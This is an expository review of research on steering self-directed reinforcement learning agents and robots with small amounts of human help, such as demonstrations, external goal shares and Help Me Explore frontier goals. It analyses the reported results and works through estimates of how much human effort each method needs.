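In another version, using each object requires all the steps for the one before it, so every demonstration of a hard object includes demonstrations of the easier ones. After 400,000 steps, the random agent had not mastered the third object and was spending many of its imitation updates on the first two, which it had already mastered. The selective agent stopped imitating Bob on the first object as soon as its success with that object stopped rising, and it learned the whole set faster.

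How much the agent learned depended on which objects in the hierarchy Bob used. When Bob used only the fourth object, the agent learned to control the first four but not the last two, which were too hard to discover alone. When Bob used the fifth and sixth, the agent also learned to control the easier objects along the way. As in the fishing experiment, demonstrating something hard was more useful.

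#### Teaching in order

Bob could also teach deliberately. It demonstrated one object until the agent succeeded with it more than 90% of the time, then moved on to the next, and went back if the agent began to forget. The selective agent followed this order almost exactly, because each demonstration produced progress, which led the agent to practise the same object by itself. The random agent learned some objects before Bob had shown them.

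This is strong control over the order of learning, but it didn't make the agent learn all six objects any faster, because they were unrelated and practising one didn't help with the next. It also didn't limit the agent to the objects Bob used. In a separate test where Bob used only three of the six, the agent learned those first and then explored the others alone.

Fournier and colleagues did not try to limit the number of demonstrations. By step 400,000, Bob had given 2,000 of them, which would take a person more than five hours at ten seconds each. An agent that could choose when to watch might need fewer. *Active Choice of Teachers, Learning Strategies and Goals* (Nguyen and Oudeyer, 2018) describes a robot that decides when, what and whom to imitate.

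### Robots that start from a few demonstrations

Several recent systems use a small amount of human data to start a much longer period of practice, but they differ in what they take from the data.

*PlayPolicy* (He, Dou and colleagues, 2026) takes only the style of movement from human demonstrations. A person wearing a sensor glove used a robot hand to play with a cube for about 15 minutes, without any particular goal. A neural network learned to produce similar movements, and the robot then played by itself for up to five hours. A second network learned from the robot's play to predict the result of a movement. To turn the cube to a requested orientation, the simulated robot generates 1,024 playful movements, predicts where each would lead, carries out the first half of the best one and repeats.

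They counted a trial as successful if the cube came within 0.4 radians (about 23 degrees) of the requested orientation:

| Method | Simulated hand | Real hand |
|---|---|---|
| Random rotations at the same average speed as play | Not tested | 6.3% |
| Learned play, ignoring the requested orientation | 15.6% | 20.9% |
| Copying play relabelled with the orientation it reached | 25.8% | Not tested |
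| Learned play with prediction and planning | 72.7% | 68.6% |

The comparison with random rotations supports the idea that people's movements have a useful structure. It is a better test than the fishing experiment because the two methods turned the cube equally fast. In simulation, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm needed about 490 times as much experience to reach comparable success at a looser tolerance, though it was then more precise. The robot doesn't choose goals while it plays, so the person influences what it can do but gives it no goals to practise.

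*Reference Grounded Skill Discovery* (2025) uses example movements to narrow the range of skills that a simulated humanoid explores. The humanoid has 69 degrees of freedom and would find few recognisable skills by moving at random, so its space of skills is built from reference motions such as walking, running and punching. It learned to reproduce these motions and discovered variations on them, but combining them, as in walking while punching, is left to future work. This loss of breadth is more serious than the one in the fishing experiment, because walking while punching is possible.

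Demonstrations can also supply the goals directly. In *Learning from Demonstrations via Capability-Aware Goal Sampling* (2026), the agent picks a situation suited to its current ability from a demonstration and tries to reach it. It then explores from there using a network trained to imitate the demonstrator. Because this keeps its experience close to the demonstrations, the agent also practises on attempts simulated by a learned model of the world, to prepare for situations the demonstrations don't cover.

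In *Tether*, Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave a real robot arm ten human demonstrations of each of several household tasks, such as moving a pineapple from a table to a shelf. The arm then practised for 26 hours. In choosing each task, the program favours those with few successes so far. If the chosen task isn't possible yet, perhaps because the pineapple is in the wrong place, a model that interprets images plans steps to make it possible. The arm attempts the first step by adjusting the closest demonstration to the objects' new positions, and the model judges whether the attempt worked.

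The arm collected more than 1,000 successful attempts. People had to intervene five times, for about a minute in total. This affected 0.26% of attempts, which implies about 1,900 attempts and a success rate above 50%. Networks trained on the successful attempts performed about as well as ones trained on human demonstrations. The arm chose what to practise and when, but only from a list of tasks its designers had written, so the only new variety was in the positions of the objects.

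Even a single demonstration can save time if the task has several stages. *ReSkill* (2026) compares programs that an AI agent developed for a robot with and without reading one demonstration first. With the demonstration, the first success came sooner for building a tower (0.7 hours against 3.6) and sorting objects (1.5 against 3.6), but later for stacking blocks (0.7 against 0.5) and stacking bowls (2.9 against 0.5). There was only one assisted program per task, so the poor result for bowls could be bad luck. In the tower task, the demonstration helped by showing that the pillars had to go up before the long board, which an agent practising alone can easily miss. Nguyen reports that showing a robot how to divide a long task into simpler ones can replace a demonstration of the whole sequence of movements.

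## Splitting practice between human goals and the agent's own

Proposing a goal takes a person less effort than demonstrating it, but every episode used for a human goal is one the agent can't use for its own goals, so practice has to be divided between the two.

The simplest way is to choose at random. Akakzia (2022), in *Teaching Predicate-based Autotelic Agents*, calls agents that do this hybrid goal exploration processes. Before each episode, the program flips a weighted coin. With probability q the goal comes from outside, and otherwise the agent picks one that it has already reached. The overall chance of practising a goal is then

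p_goal = (1 − q) × p_discovered + q × p_external.

Here p_discovered is the chance that the agent's own sampler picks the goal, which is zero for any goal it has never reached. p_external is the chance that the outside source proposes it, and q is the external share. The coin flip doesn't depend on how well the agent is doing.

Suppose the agent has discovered 1,000 goals and a person has supplied 10 others, and the agent chooses uniformly within each set. If it spends a fraction q = 0.05 of its episodes on the person's goals, it practises each of them in 0.5% of episodes and each of its own in 0.095%, so a human goal gets about five times as much practice.

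The two sources are less independent than they look in the formula, because p_discovered also depends on what happens in the external episodes. If the arm tries to lift a block to a high target and only gets halfway, the halfway point becomes a discovered goal that the agent can later practise by itself. A human goal can therefore affect more of the training than q suggests.

### Raising the share from 0 to 100%

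Akakzia tested six values of q on three simulated tasks. A program in the simulator drew the external goals from the full range of achievable goals.

In the first task, a robot arm carries a block to a target point on the table or in the air. In the second, a robot hand moves an egg-shaped object to a given position and orientation. In the third, the same hand turns a cube to a given orientation. The agents first made random movements for 9,500 episodes to collect some initial goals. They then trained for 100,000 episodes on block placing or 350,000 on the hand tasks, with hindsight relabelling throughout. These were their success rates on goals drawn by the simulator:

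| External share | Block placing | Egg | Cube |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.63 ± 0.10 | 0.93 ± 0.05 | 0.53 ± 0.08 |
| 5% | 0.74 ± 0.11 | 0.87 ± 0.03 | 0.50 ± 0.04 |
| 10% | 0.83 ± 0.12 | 0.97 ± 0.03 | 0.51 ± 0.12 |
| 20% | 0.89 ± 0.04 | 0.92 ± 0.03 | 0.53 ± 0.10 |
| 50% | 0.99 ± 0.01 | 0.99 ± 0.01 | 0.63 ± 0.09 |
| 100% | 0.99 ± 0.01 | 0.97 ± 0.03 | 0.67 ± 0.15 |

In block placing, the gap between no external goals and only external goals is 0.36. An external-goal share of 5% closes 0.11 of this gap, or about 31%. A share of 10% closes about 56%, 20% closes about 72%, and 50% closes all of it. The gain per percentage point is largest at the start, at about 6% of the gap up to a share of 5%, and falls to just under 1% between shares of 20% and 50%.

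These fractions are rough. The ± ranges, which presumably show the spread between training runs, overlap for shares of 0% and 5%. If the 5% result were lower by its full margin, the improvement would disappear, and if it were higher by as much, it would close 61% of the gap. The 20% result is more certain.

In the other two tasks, small shares of external goals made no clear difference. With the egg, the agent did slightly worse at 5% than with none. With the cube, success stayed between 0.50 and 0.53 up to a share of 20%, then rose. Akakzia interprets the cube results as an improvement with more external goals, but the rise is about as large as the margins of error.

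The test goals also came from the same program as the external goals, so, as Akakzia points out, an agent with a larger external share gets more practice on the kind of goal it is tested on. That won't matter to someone who only wants the agent to learn the goals they give it, but the table doesn't show how the agent's other behaviour changed.

### Why the benefit depends on the task

In block placing, the agent without external goals rarely lifted the block. Random movements mostly push the block around the table, so nearly all of the goals the agent discovers are at table height, and practising those seldom leads to higher ones. When a larger share of practice went to external goals, the block ended up in the air more often.

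Akakzia also estimated the entropy of the outcomes in each stretch of 1,900 episodes, which is higher when the outcomes are more spread out. When 10% or fewer of the episodes were external, entropy levelled off in the block and egg tasks and fell in the cube task, probably because an agent's movements become less random as it learns, so it makes fewer accidental discoveries. Larger shares of external episodes raised entropy in all three tasks. But the estimate seems to include the external episodes, so it doesn't show how much the agent's self-directed behaviour changed.

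Almost any finger movement shifts and turns the egg-shaped object, so the agent begins with a wide variety of goals and reaches 93% success without help. This leaves little room for external goals to improve its performance.

Even the agent that practised only external goals succeeded with the cube just 67% of the time. External goals might be expected to help more here, because the cube is much harder to turn by accident, but this result means a lack of suitable goals is probably only part of the problem. The finger movements themselves also seem hard to learn.

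In a fourth task, the hand had to put its five fingertips in given positions. External goals made the outcomes *less* varied, because any finger movement produces a new arrangement and the agent without external goals already produced a great many. Few of these were close to the arrangements in the test, however, and this agent had a lower success rate than every agent with external goals, including the one with a share of 5%.

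So human goals can broaden or narrow what an agent does. They broadened it in block placing, where the agent was stuck in a small part of the space, and narrowed it in the fingertip task, where the agent had spread its practice over arrangements nobody had asked for. In both cases the agent became better at the goals people had chosen.

### From shares to numbers of goals

A 5% share of 100,000 episodes is 5,000 goals. At ten seconds each, proposing them would take a person about 14 hours, and few people would do this to teach an arm to move one block. In the hand tasks, the same share is 17,500 goals, or about 49 hours, with no clear benefit.

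The number of *different* goals could be much smaller, since q only counts episodes. A person could supply 50 target positions in about eight minutes, and the agent could attempt each one 100 times. Akakzia's experiments don't show how well this would work, because the simulator drew a new goal for each external episode. Nearby targets require similar movements, so 50 positions might be nearly as useful as 5,000 if they were spread over the whole space, but probably not if they were all in one corner.

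Akakzia also tested a 1% share in simulated mazes, again with a program as the partner, but with a method that fits proposals to what the agent can already do. In a maze with a narrow opening, the agent stayed in the first room when it practiced alone, but reached the other rooms when 1% of its episodes were social. In two of the mazes, a 10% share was enough for the agent to master every area. In the hardest maze, an agent with a 1% share eventually discovered about as many areas as agents with 10% or 100%, but it couldn't reliably return to all of them. A few proposals may be enough for an agent to discover new places, but learning to reach them reliably takes more practice.

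#### Small amounts of human-written material

Yu, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision*, tried something similar with language models and questions collected from the web. One copy of a model writes questions, a second copy tries to answer them, and both learn from the results. The researchers added a random 1% or 5% of a collection of 232,000 questions, which is about 2,300 or 11,600. They compared this with a method that uses no human questions and one that trains on the whole collection. These are average scores on nine tests of mathematics and general reasoning:

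| Human questions | 4-billion-parameter model | 8-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48.2 | 53.7 |
| 1% | 49.9 | 55.1 |
| 5% | 50.7 | 56.7 |
| All | 54.3 | 56.0 |

Training on a 1% sample closed about 28% of the gap between using none of the collection and using all of it for the smaller model, and about 61% for the larger one. With 5%, the larger model did better than with the whole collection. But the larger model's gap is only 2.3 points and the scores have no margins of error, so the exact fractions mean little.

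These percentages are shares of a collection, not of training episodes, so they are not values of q. The human questions also influence the questions the model sets for itself, because the copy that writes questions often sees a few human ones as examples. This may be why a small sample had such a large effect. When all the human questions came from one subject, such as physics, the model usually improved most in that subject, which suggests people can steer what it learns by choosing which questions to include.

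### Changing the share during training

With a fixed q, the agent spends the same share of its episodes on external goals throughout training, including at the start, when it may be nowhere near reaching them. Pitis, Chan and colleagues (2020), in *Maximum Entropy Gain Exploration for Long Horizon Multi-goal Reinforcement Learning*, show that this can waste many episodes. They trained a robot arm to lift a box, with all of its goals coming from the task. As they raised the target height, the arm could no longer learn the task in a reasonable time, even with hindsight relabelling. Akakzia's agent with an external share of 100% probably succeeded at block placing only because many of the simulator's targets were on or near the table.

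Pitis and colleagues therefore start with no external goals and add them as the agent becomes ready. Their external share is

α = 1 / max(K − 3, 1),

where K is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how poorly the outcomes the agent has reached so far cover the external goals. If some external goals are completely outside what it has reached, K is infinite and α is 0. The agent then practises only its own goals, and favours ones it has rarely reached. When K falls to 13, one episode in ten is external. At 5 it is every second episode, and at 4 or below it is all of them. On difficult mazes and block-stacking tasks, this agent needed less than a tenth of the experience that the best earlier methods did.

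This is a good way to reach distant goals, but it gives a person little control over early exploration. The agent explores in every direction, whatever the person wants, until its outcomes overlap with the external goals. That works in a maze but would take far longer in a kitchen with 50,000 possible outcomes. The method also needs a distribution of external goals to compare with, which a person with only three requests can't really provide. The alternative is to use external goals from the start but choose ones that the agent can almost reach.

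### Adding human goals to the agent's own repertoire

A person can also add goals to the agent's repertoire and let its sampler decide when to practise them. In the earlier example, with 1,000 discovered goals and 10 human ones, the choice of sampler makes a large difference:

| How the agent chooses | Practice for each human goal |
|---|---|
| Coin flip with an external share of 5% | 1 in 200 episodes |
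| Uniformly among all 1,010 goals | 1 in 1,010 |
| By learning progress, with 20% random choice, before any progress on the goal | 1 in 5,050 |
| The same, once the goal is one of 100 on which the agent is improving equally fast | About 1 in 120 |

Uniform sampling gives a new goal the same chance of being practised as any other, though that chance shrinks as the repertoire grows. With sampling by learning progress, the agent rarely practises a new goal at first, but if it begins to improve, it practises the goal more often than it would under uniform sampling. Once the agent has mastered the goal, progress stops and practice becomes rare again.

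As in the grid world with Bob, the agent might never begin to practise the new goal without some random choice. In *HERAKLES* (Carta, Gaven and colleagues, 2025), a language model picks subgoals for a smaller network to carry out, and every subgoal has a minimum chance of being available, which avoids the same problem.

#### Predicting progress on new goals

When there are many goals, a minimum chance of being chosen guarantees each one very few attempts. The sampler that Gaven and colleagues tested on 25,000 goals starts by choosing at random and ends up choosing by learning progress 80% of the time and at random the other 20%. At that final rate, a goal with no estimated progress comes up about once in 125,000 episodes, or four times in a training run of 500,000. That is far too few to measure a success rate, let alone a change in it.

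The MAGELLAN method predicts the agent's success from a goal's wording, so it can estimate progress even on a goal the agent has never tried. It estimates progress by comparing the predictions of the newest and oldest saved versions of its network.

Gaven and colleagues tested the predictions on goals not used in training. The average error was 0.11, compared with 0.53 for a method that keeps a separate record for each goal and assumes zero success on new ones. For goals the agent could already achieve, such as "grasp rabbit", the errors were 0.01 and 0.98 respectively. The predictions were less accurate for growing carnivores, the hardest kind of goal, with an average error of 0.30 and a tendency to overestimate how well the agent would do.

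They then tested what happens when the set of goals changes. They took one training run and, at ten points 50,000 episodes apart, replaced all of the goals with new ones of the same kinds. From each point they continued training for 50,000 episodes with four different samplers, using eight runs of each. The results depended on what the agent was learning at the time:

- After 50,000 episodes, the agent could grasp objects and grow plants but was making no progress on anything else. MAGELLAN had no advantage, because there was no progress to predict.
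- After 150,000 episodes, the agent was learning to grow carnivores. MAGELLAN predicted progress on the new carnivore goals too, so the agent kept practising them. It did better than with uniform sampling or separate records, and about as well as with categories that the researchers had defined by hand.
- Later on, only a few carnivore goals were left to learn. With uniform sampling or separate records, the agent's success fell after the change and had not recovered 50,000 episodes later. With MAGELLAN it stayed high.

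Averaged over all ten points, agents with uniform sampling did worse than they had just before the change. Most of the goals they practised were impossible, which seems to have disrupted skills they already had.

The agent should therefore pick up a human goal quickly if it resembles something the agent is currently learning, but is more likely to neglect an unfamiliar kind of goal. Until the agent could grow plants, for example, MAGELLAN's network grouped goals about growing animals with the impossible ones. This is a problem for steering, because human goals are most valuable when they lead to skills the agent would not find by itself. The tests don't show how serious the problem is, because they replaced the whole set of goals with program-generated goals of familiar kinds and never added just a few unfamiliar ones.

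Other samplers can also skip human goals. Yu and colleagues train only on questions of middling difficulty, and they filter both human questions and the model's own this way. A human question that is much too hard has no direct effect on the answering model until it improves, though the questions that pass the filter receive extra weight.

*Unsupervised Learning of Efficient Exploration* (2026) suggests measuring progress by how well the agent performs after it has had a chance to adapt to a goal, instead of by its immediate performance, but leaves this idea to future work. It might help with a new goal that the agent fails at first but can learn in a few tries. For now, the coin flip is the more dependable way to ensure that an agent practises an unfamiliar human goal, although the agent will also keep using episodes on goals that turn out to be impossible or that it has already mastered.

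## Proposing goals just beyond what the agent can do

A partner can avoid wasting episodes like this by choosing goals the agent can almost reach. Akakzia and colleagues designed a protocol for this called Help Me Explore (HME). They tested it with a program as the partner and GANGSTR, the simulated arm that arranges five blocks, as the agent.

The protocol draws on the psychologist Lev Vygotsky, who used the term "zone of proximal development" for the things a child can't yet do alone but can do with help from someone more capable. A teacher working within this zone first makes sure the child has the simpler skills, then asks for slightly more.

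### From a stack of three to a stack of four

The partner has a map of the possible arrangements of the five blocks, which links two arrangements if moving a single block turns one into the other. It also keeps a list of every arrangement the agent has produced so far. By comparing the map with the list, the partner finds frontier goals, which are arrangements the agent has already reached that are one move away from one it hasn't reached, called the beyond goal.

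Once the arm has discovered some easy arrangements, a certain share of its episodes are social. Suppose it has built some stacks of three but never a stack of four. A social episode could then go like this:

1. The episode begins with all five blocks on the table. The partner's list includes a stack with green on blue on red, and the yellow and purple blocks lying apart.
2. According to the map, putting yellow on top would make a stack of four that is not on the list. The partner therefore proposes the stack of three as the frontier goal.
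3. The arm tries to build it, going through simpler arrangements that it knows. If it fails, the partner proposes nothing more in that episode.
4. If it succeeds, the partner proposes the stack of four. The arm already has three blocks stacked in front of it, so it only has to place one more.
5. If that works, the stack of four joins the repertoire and the agent can choose it in self-directed episodes. If not, the agent stores the two goals as a pair, which it can rehearse later without the partner.

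There are 60 possible stacks of three (5 × 4 × 3 orders of colours), and each can become either of two stacks of four. An agent practising alone rarely adds the fourth block. If it knows 4,000 arrangements and chooses among them at random, it picks a stack of three in only 1.5% of episodes. Even when it has built one, its goal doesn't include a fourth block, so it adds one only by accident.

### What a small share of proposals achieved

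Akakzia and colleagues varied the share of social episodes and trained five agents at each level. They measured the average success rate across the eleven test classes:

| Social episodes | Result |
|---|---|
| None | Never builds stacks of four or five, and does not master the other complex classes |
| 0.1% | Significantly better than none, and begins to master complex classes |
| 0.2% | Discovers and masters all eleven classes |
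| 5% or 20% | Learns faster than with 100% |
| 100% | Also much better than none |

Every agent with social episodes outperformed the one without by more than 30%. Each class has equal weight, so an agent that masters seven classes and completely fails the other four would score 64%. A few difficult classes are therefore enough to explain a gap this large.

The learning curves for stacks of four and five show how the proposals helped. The agent produced none of these stacks until the partner began to propose them. It then produced them more and more often, and its success rate rose only after that.

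The agent could already find some other complex arrangements alone, such as two separate stacks of two, but its success rate on them rose only once the partner began proposing goals. Akakzia and colleagues conclude that the partner also makes difficult arrangements easier to reach, by leading the agent through a stepping stone. The partner's beyond goals are always ones the agent has never reached, so it was presumably proposing the same shapes in other colours.

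These shares are far smaller than those in the coin-flip experiments, where the arm needed external goals in half of its episodes to reach its best performance at placing a single block. The comparison is loose because the tasks and agents differed, but it makes sense that a proposal helps more when it fits what the agent can already do.

A 5% or 20% share of social episodes probably worked better than 100% because the agent needs to practise the arrangements it has already found, and it gets most of this practice in self-directed episodes. The partner also stops proposing goals once no frontier goals are left. At a share of 20%, this happened about 30% of the way through training, so only about 6% of all episodes were social.

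The exact threshold probably depends on the agent and partner. Akakzia later tested a version in which the agent decides when to ask for a proposal. A share of 0.5% gave a success rate of 87% on a similar test, and a share of 7% gave 93%.

#### How much of the goal space the test covers

Akakzia and colleagues conclude that 0.2% is enough to master "all possible semantic configurations", meaning all of the roughly 70,000 physically possible arrangements. But the eleven test classes together contain at most 765 arrangements, about 1% of the total. These are the ones people can easily describe, so they may well be the ones that matter most to a person. Results on them are weaker evidence that the agent has mastered the other arrangements.

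The later version suggests that an agent can do very well on the test classes without having discovered most of what is possible. The agent that scored 93% on them had reached only about 20% of the arrangements on a map of 12,666.

### Getting back to the frontier

The partner can propose a beyond goal only after the arm has rebuilt the frontier goal. GANGSTR reaches the frontier goal using its own graph, which it builds during training. Each point in the graph is an arrangement of blocks it has seen, and each link is a change it can make by moving one block.

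The program estimates how often the arm succeeds at each link. Each estimate starts at 0.5, and every attempt moves it 1% of the way towards 1 after a success or towards 0 after a failure. The program multiplies the estimates for a route's links to get the chance of completing the whole route. For example, if one route to a stack has two links with estimates of 0.9 and 0.5, and another has three links at 0.9 each, their chances are 0.45 and about 0.73, so the longer route is more likely to succeed.

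During training, the agent sometimes takes the safest route and sometimes one of the five shortest, which lets it collect results on links it has rarely tried. In tests, it always takes the safest route.

The program leaves out changes that involve more than one block, and pools the results for links that differ only in the colours of the blocks. Without these steps, the graph would grow to more than 500,000 links, most with too few attempts for a reliable estimate. There are 120 ways to arrange five colours, so pooling gives up to 120 times as many results per link and makes the estimates up to about 11 times more precise.

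Akakzia and colleagues also trained an agent without the graph, which had to aim directly at the final arrangement. With the same 0.2% of social episodes, its success rate was more than 45% lower. Adding one intermediate step, the arrangement immediately before the goal, improved performance by 25%. With two intermediate steps, the agent did as well on average as with the full route, but its results varied more between runs.

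Losing the graph therefore seems to have been worse than losing the partner. An agent with the graph could still build many arrangements without any social episodes, but an agent without the graph often couldn't carry out the proposals it was given. The few proposals were enough for this particular agent, which was already good at returning to places it had been.

### Could the agent have chosen these goals by itself?

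If a better goal sampler could find the same stepping stones, the agent would not need a partner. Akakzia and colleagues tested this with the two samplers from the first section.

The sampler based on learning progress had an advantage, because its groups of goals were the same eleven classes used in the test. It still did worse than the agent for which 0.2% of episodes were social. The other sampler used three neural networks that each estimated how well the agent would do on a goal. Before each episode, it drew 1,000 known goals and favoured those on which the networks disagreed most. It also did worse than the agent with the partner.

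Both methods tend to undersample easy goals, which Akakzia argues can be the best stepping stones. Suppose the arm can build a stack of three every time. Its success rate is no longer changing, so its learning progress is zero, and the three networks' predictions of its success are probably similar. Both samplers then sample other goals more often, even though the stack of three is now a reliable base for a fourth block.

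Akakzia also tried three agents that explored from known goals without a partner. One chose goals at random, one chose goals it had rarely reached, and one chose goals on which it was making progress. After reaching a goal, each agent made random movements. All three found some stacks of three, but none found a stack of four or five. The agent with a partner did better than all of them.

These comparisons are useful, but the partner had information that the samplers didn't. It knew which arrangements were possible and which known ones were next to them. An agent might get some of this information from its own experience, for example by returning to arrangements that have recently led to new ones. Akakzia describes such methods but did not include them in the comparisons.

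It is also unclear whether the frontier goals or the beyond goals matter more, because no comparison tested the partner's frontier goals without the beyond goals. If random movements after building a well-chosen stack of three were enough to find a stack of four, a person would only have to say which known arrangements were promising.

### How many proposals is 0.2%?

The training program ran 24 copies of the simulation at once. Each copy completed 10 episodes per cycle, and an epoch had 50 cycles, so each epoch contained 12,000 episodes. If 0.2% of these were social, there would be 24 social episodes per epoch.

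The number of epochs has to be inferred from the later experiments, for which Akakzia reports that 1,200 episodes were 0.5% of training. This implies a total of about 240,000 episodes, or 20 epochs. If the original runs were equally long, 0.2% of training would be about 480 social episodes.

Each social episode begins with one frontier goal, and a beyond goal follows only if the agent reaches it. In the later experiments, when the partner intervened at a fixed rate, it proposed about one beyond goal for every five frontier goals. At that ratio, 480 social episodes would include about 580 proposals, roughly 100 of them beyond goals. A person who needed ten seconds for each proposal would spend about an hour and a half.

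This estimate could be several times too high or too low. The original paper also describes a cycle as the pursuit of one goal through up to ten intermediate goals. If the 0.2% refers to cycles, there would be only about 48 social episodes.

Even the higher number, about 100 beyond goals, is less than half of the 240 different stacks of four and five blocks. The agent must have learned most of these stacks without a proposal for that exact order of colours. This is possible because its neural network treats the blocks as interchangeable. If each block had a different shape and weight, the partner would probably have to propose many more goals.

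### How minimal is the help?

Akakzia and colleagues call the interventions minimal. In some ways they are, since the partner doesn't demonstrate anything or touch the blocks, whereas the earlier three-block agent's partner stacked some of them in advance. But the number of proposals doesn't measure the work of deciding what to propose.

The program makes that decision with a complete map and a perfect record. It builds the map by starting with the blocks in separate columns of a grid, moving one at a time, and recording each new arrangement until it has found them all. This is easy with five identical cubes. Akakzia notes that programming in such knowledge can quickly become complicated in other environments, and that checking the learner's progress can use a significant part of the training budget.

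#### Working without a complete map

A person who wants tall towers doesn't need a map of every arrangement, because they know that a stack of four is a stack of three with one more block. Akakzia's later experiments come close to testing a partner who knows only this. The partner was still a program, but its map contained only 321 arrangements: the blocks lying apart, and every stack of two, three, four or five.

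When the agent asked for proposals in about 7% of its episodes, it reached 97% of these 321 arrangements, while an agent that received no proposals reached 10%. Average success across ten test classes was 93% with proposals and 75% without. Stacks of four and five make up two of the ten classes, so mastering these alone could raise the average by as much as 20 points.

The effect on everything else was much smaller. The agent reached 20% of the map's 12,666 arrangements, up from 14%, but the 20% figure has a margin of 13 points, so there may have been no real increase. With proposals in about half of its episodes, the agent reached 21%, with a margin of one point. These results are some of the clearest evidence so far that a partner can steer what an agent discovers. With a partner who knew only about towers, the agent learned to build nearly all of them and a modest number of other things.

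In the maze experiments, the partner's map was an ordered list of areas, which anyone with a floor plan could supply. Such a map would be much harder to make for a kitchen, where many different actions could lead to something new.

#### Knowing what the agent can do

A person who has no record of the agent's discoveries might propose a goal it mastered long ago or one that is far too hard. No one can watch 24 simulated arms for 240,000 episodes, but the program could keep the record and show the person a summary.

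The record in these experiments includes every arrangement the agent has reached even once, which Akakzia points out could be pure luck. The partner may therefore propose a frontier goal that the agent can't reliably reach, which would help explain why only about one frontier goal in five led to a beyond goal. A person might avoid proposing such goals. GANGSTR's graph already contains estimates of how reliably the arm can make each move, so the program could offer the person only arrangements that the arm can usually rebuild.

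#### Saying what the goal is

The program sends the agent a value for each of the 30 yes-or-no facts. A person would find setting them all by hand tedious and could easily make a mistake. Akakzia suggests letting people give only the facts they care about, since many of the others follow from them. For instance, if two blocks are stacked, they must also be close together.

Ordinary language would be easier still. A person could say "build a pyramid", and a network like the one in the three-block agent could generate arrangements that fit. The agent would choose one and build it, and the partner would then choose a beyond goal next to it. The person also wouldn't have to repeat the request for each order of colours.

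Preparing the proposals in batches would also save time. If 480 social episodes were spread over a 20-hour run, the length of the later experiments, one would come up every two and a half minutes. Few people would want to respond that often, but they could look at a summary once an hour and write down what to try next, especially if a single sentence covered many arrangements.

#### When the partner is wrong

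A person without a map will sometimes propose an impossible goal. With blocks this is easy to avoid, since most people know that a pyramid can't balance on its tip, but it may be harder in an unfamiliar environment. The original agent spends half of its self-directed episodes rehearsing proposals that it failed to reach, so an impossible goal could waste many episodes unless the program removed it. The experiments don't show how much harm such mistakes would do, because the HME partner chose from a map of possible arrangements.

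Researchers can use language models to study less perfect partners. *Augmenting Autotelic Agents with Large Language Models* (Colas, 2023) describes LMA3, an agent in a text-based world whose partner is a language model. The model suggests new goals and divides each one into subgoals that the agent has already mastered. This resembles a beyond goal with several frontier goals leading up to it, but the suggestions come from the model's general knowledge rather than a hand-built set of goals.

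The agent mastered a large variety of skills, which suggests that a partner with common sense can propose useful goals without knowing exactly what the agent can do. But a language model can make far more suggestions than a person would have time for, so it can be wrong more often and still help the agent learn.

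## Letting the agent decide when to ask for a goal

A partner who proposes goals at random moments will sometimes interrupt an agent that is learning well by itself and ignore one that is stuck. Few people have time to watch for the right moment, so another option is to let the agent ask. Nguyen and Oudeyer argue that this suits both sides, because help arrives when the learner needs it and the teacher doesn't have to monitor the learner.

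In the first experiments with the five-block arm, Akakzia and colleagues set the share of social episodes in advance. Akakzia later replaced this fixed share with a rule that makes the agent ask more often when its progress slows. The partner was still a program that proposed a frontier goal and then a beyond goal, and the agent could not influence the choice of either.

### Asking when progress stalls

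As in MAGELLAN, the agent's learning progress on a goal is the absolute difference between a neural network's newer and older predictions of its success. The agent averages this over all the goals it has discovered, and asks for a proposal with probability

P(ask) = exp(−β × mean learning progress),

where β is a number chosen by the researcher. If there is no progress at all, the agent always asks. If the mean progress is 0.02, meaning that predicted success has changed by two percentage points on average, the probability is 0.67 for β = 20, 0.37 for β = 50 and 0.02 for β = 200. With a high β, the agent asks only when it has almost stopped changing.

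This is a crude way to detect that an agent is stuck. Because the differences are absolute, an agent that is forgetting its skills seems to be making progress, so it asks for goals less often even though it may need more help.

Averaging progress over every known goal is also a problem, because mastered goals show no progress and lower the average, which makes the agent ask more often. Suppose the agent has mastered 980 of its 1,000 goals and is improving by 0.2 on the other 20. Its mean progress is only 0.004, so with β = 50 it asks in 82% of episodes, although it still has plenty to learn alone. Akakzia says mastered goals make the agent ask too rarely, but this seems to be a mistake.

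Akakzia suggests averaging over only the goals with the most progress, or having the agent ask less while it is discovering many new goals. The language-model agent that Carta and colleagues built estimates its progress on each goal from its current situation. An agent could also use a similar estimate to decide to ask for a goal when nothing within reach is worth practising.

### Where the proposals sent the agent

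Akakzia trained five agents for each of several values of β. The partner had the small map of 321 arrangements, which covers little besides single stacks. In this table, success is the average over ten test classes, and the last two columns give the share of arrangements that the agent produced at least once:

| Agent | Social episodes | Success | Partner's 321 arrangements | Wider set of 12,666 |
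|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always asks (partner has the wider map) | 100% | 0.81 | 0.22 | 0.36 |
| β = 20 | 51.6% | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.21 |
| β = 50 | 7.0% | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.20 |
| β = 100 | 0.5% | 0.87 | 0.66 | 0.19 |
| β = 200 | 0.001% | 0.72 | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| Never asks | 0% | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.14 |

Asking in 7% of episodes worked as well as asking in half of them. Asking in 0.5% of episodes, about 1,200 in total, gave roughly two thirds of the improvement in both success and coverage of the partner's arrangements.

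With β = 200, the agent asked only two or three times in the whole run and did no better than the agent that never asked. It was stuck but didn't detect it, probably because the network's predictions kept fluctuating, and these fluctuations count as progress under the rule. The shares for β = 50 and β = 100 both correspond to a steady mean progress of about 0.053, and at that level an agent with β = 200 asks once in 40,000 episodes. Doubling β from 50 to 100 cut the number of requests by a factor of 14, so it would be hard for a person to predict how often the agent will ask them for a goal at a given setting.

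The coverage figures show most directly where steering sends the agent. If we subtract the partner's 321 arrangements from the wider set, the agent with β = 50 reached about 18% of the rest, and so did the agent that asked only two or three times. These figures have margins of around 10 points, so a moderate effect in either direction is possible. But the proposals seem to have mostly led the agent to what its partner knew about, without much changing how much of the rest it explored.

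D measures how much the proposals changed what the agent did in its self-directed episodes. Coverage doesn't show this, because it counts each arrangement once, however often the agent builds it.

The agent that always asked is hard to compare with the others because it had a different partner. Akakzia found that an agent with only social episodes needed the wider map, which has about 40 times as many arrangements. The always-asking agent's lower success could be due to the lack of self-directed practice or to proposals spread across too many arrangements. In the original experiments, agents with only social episodes also learned more slowly than those with 5% or 20% social episodes, so the lack of practice probably explains some of the difference.

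This agent provides some further evidence of steering. It reached more of the wider set than any other agent but only 22% of the single stacks, which again matches what its partner knew about.

### How much the timing matters

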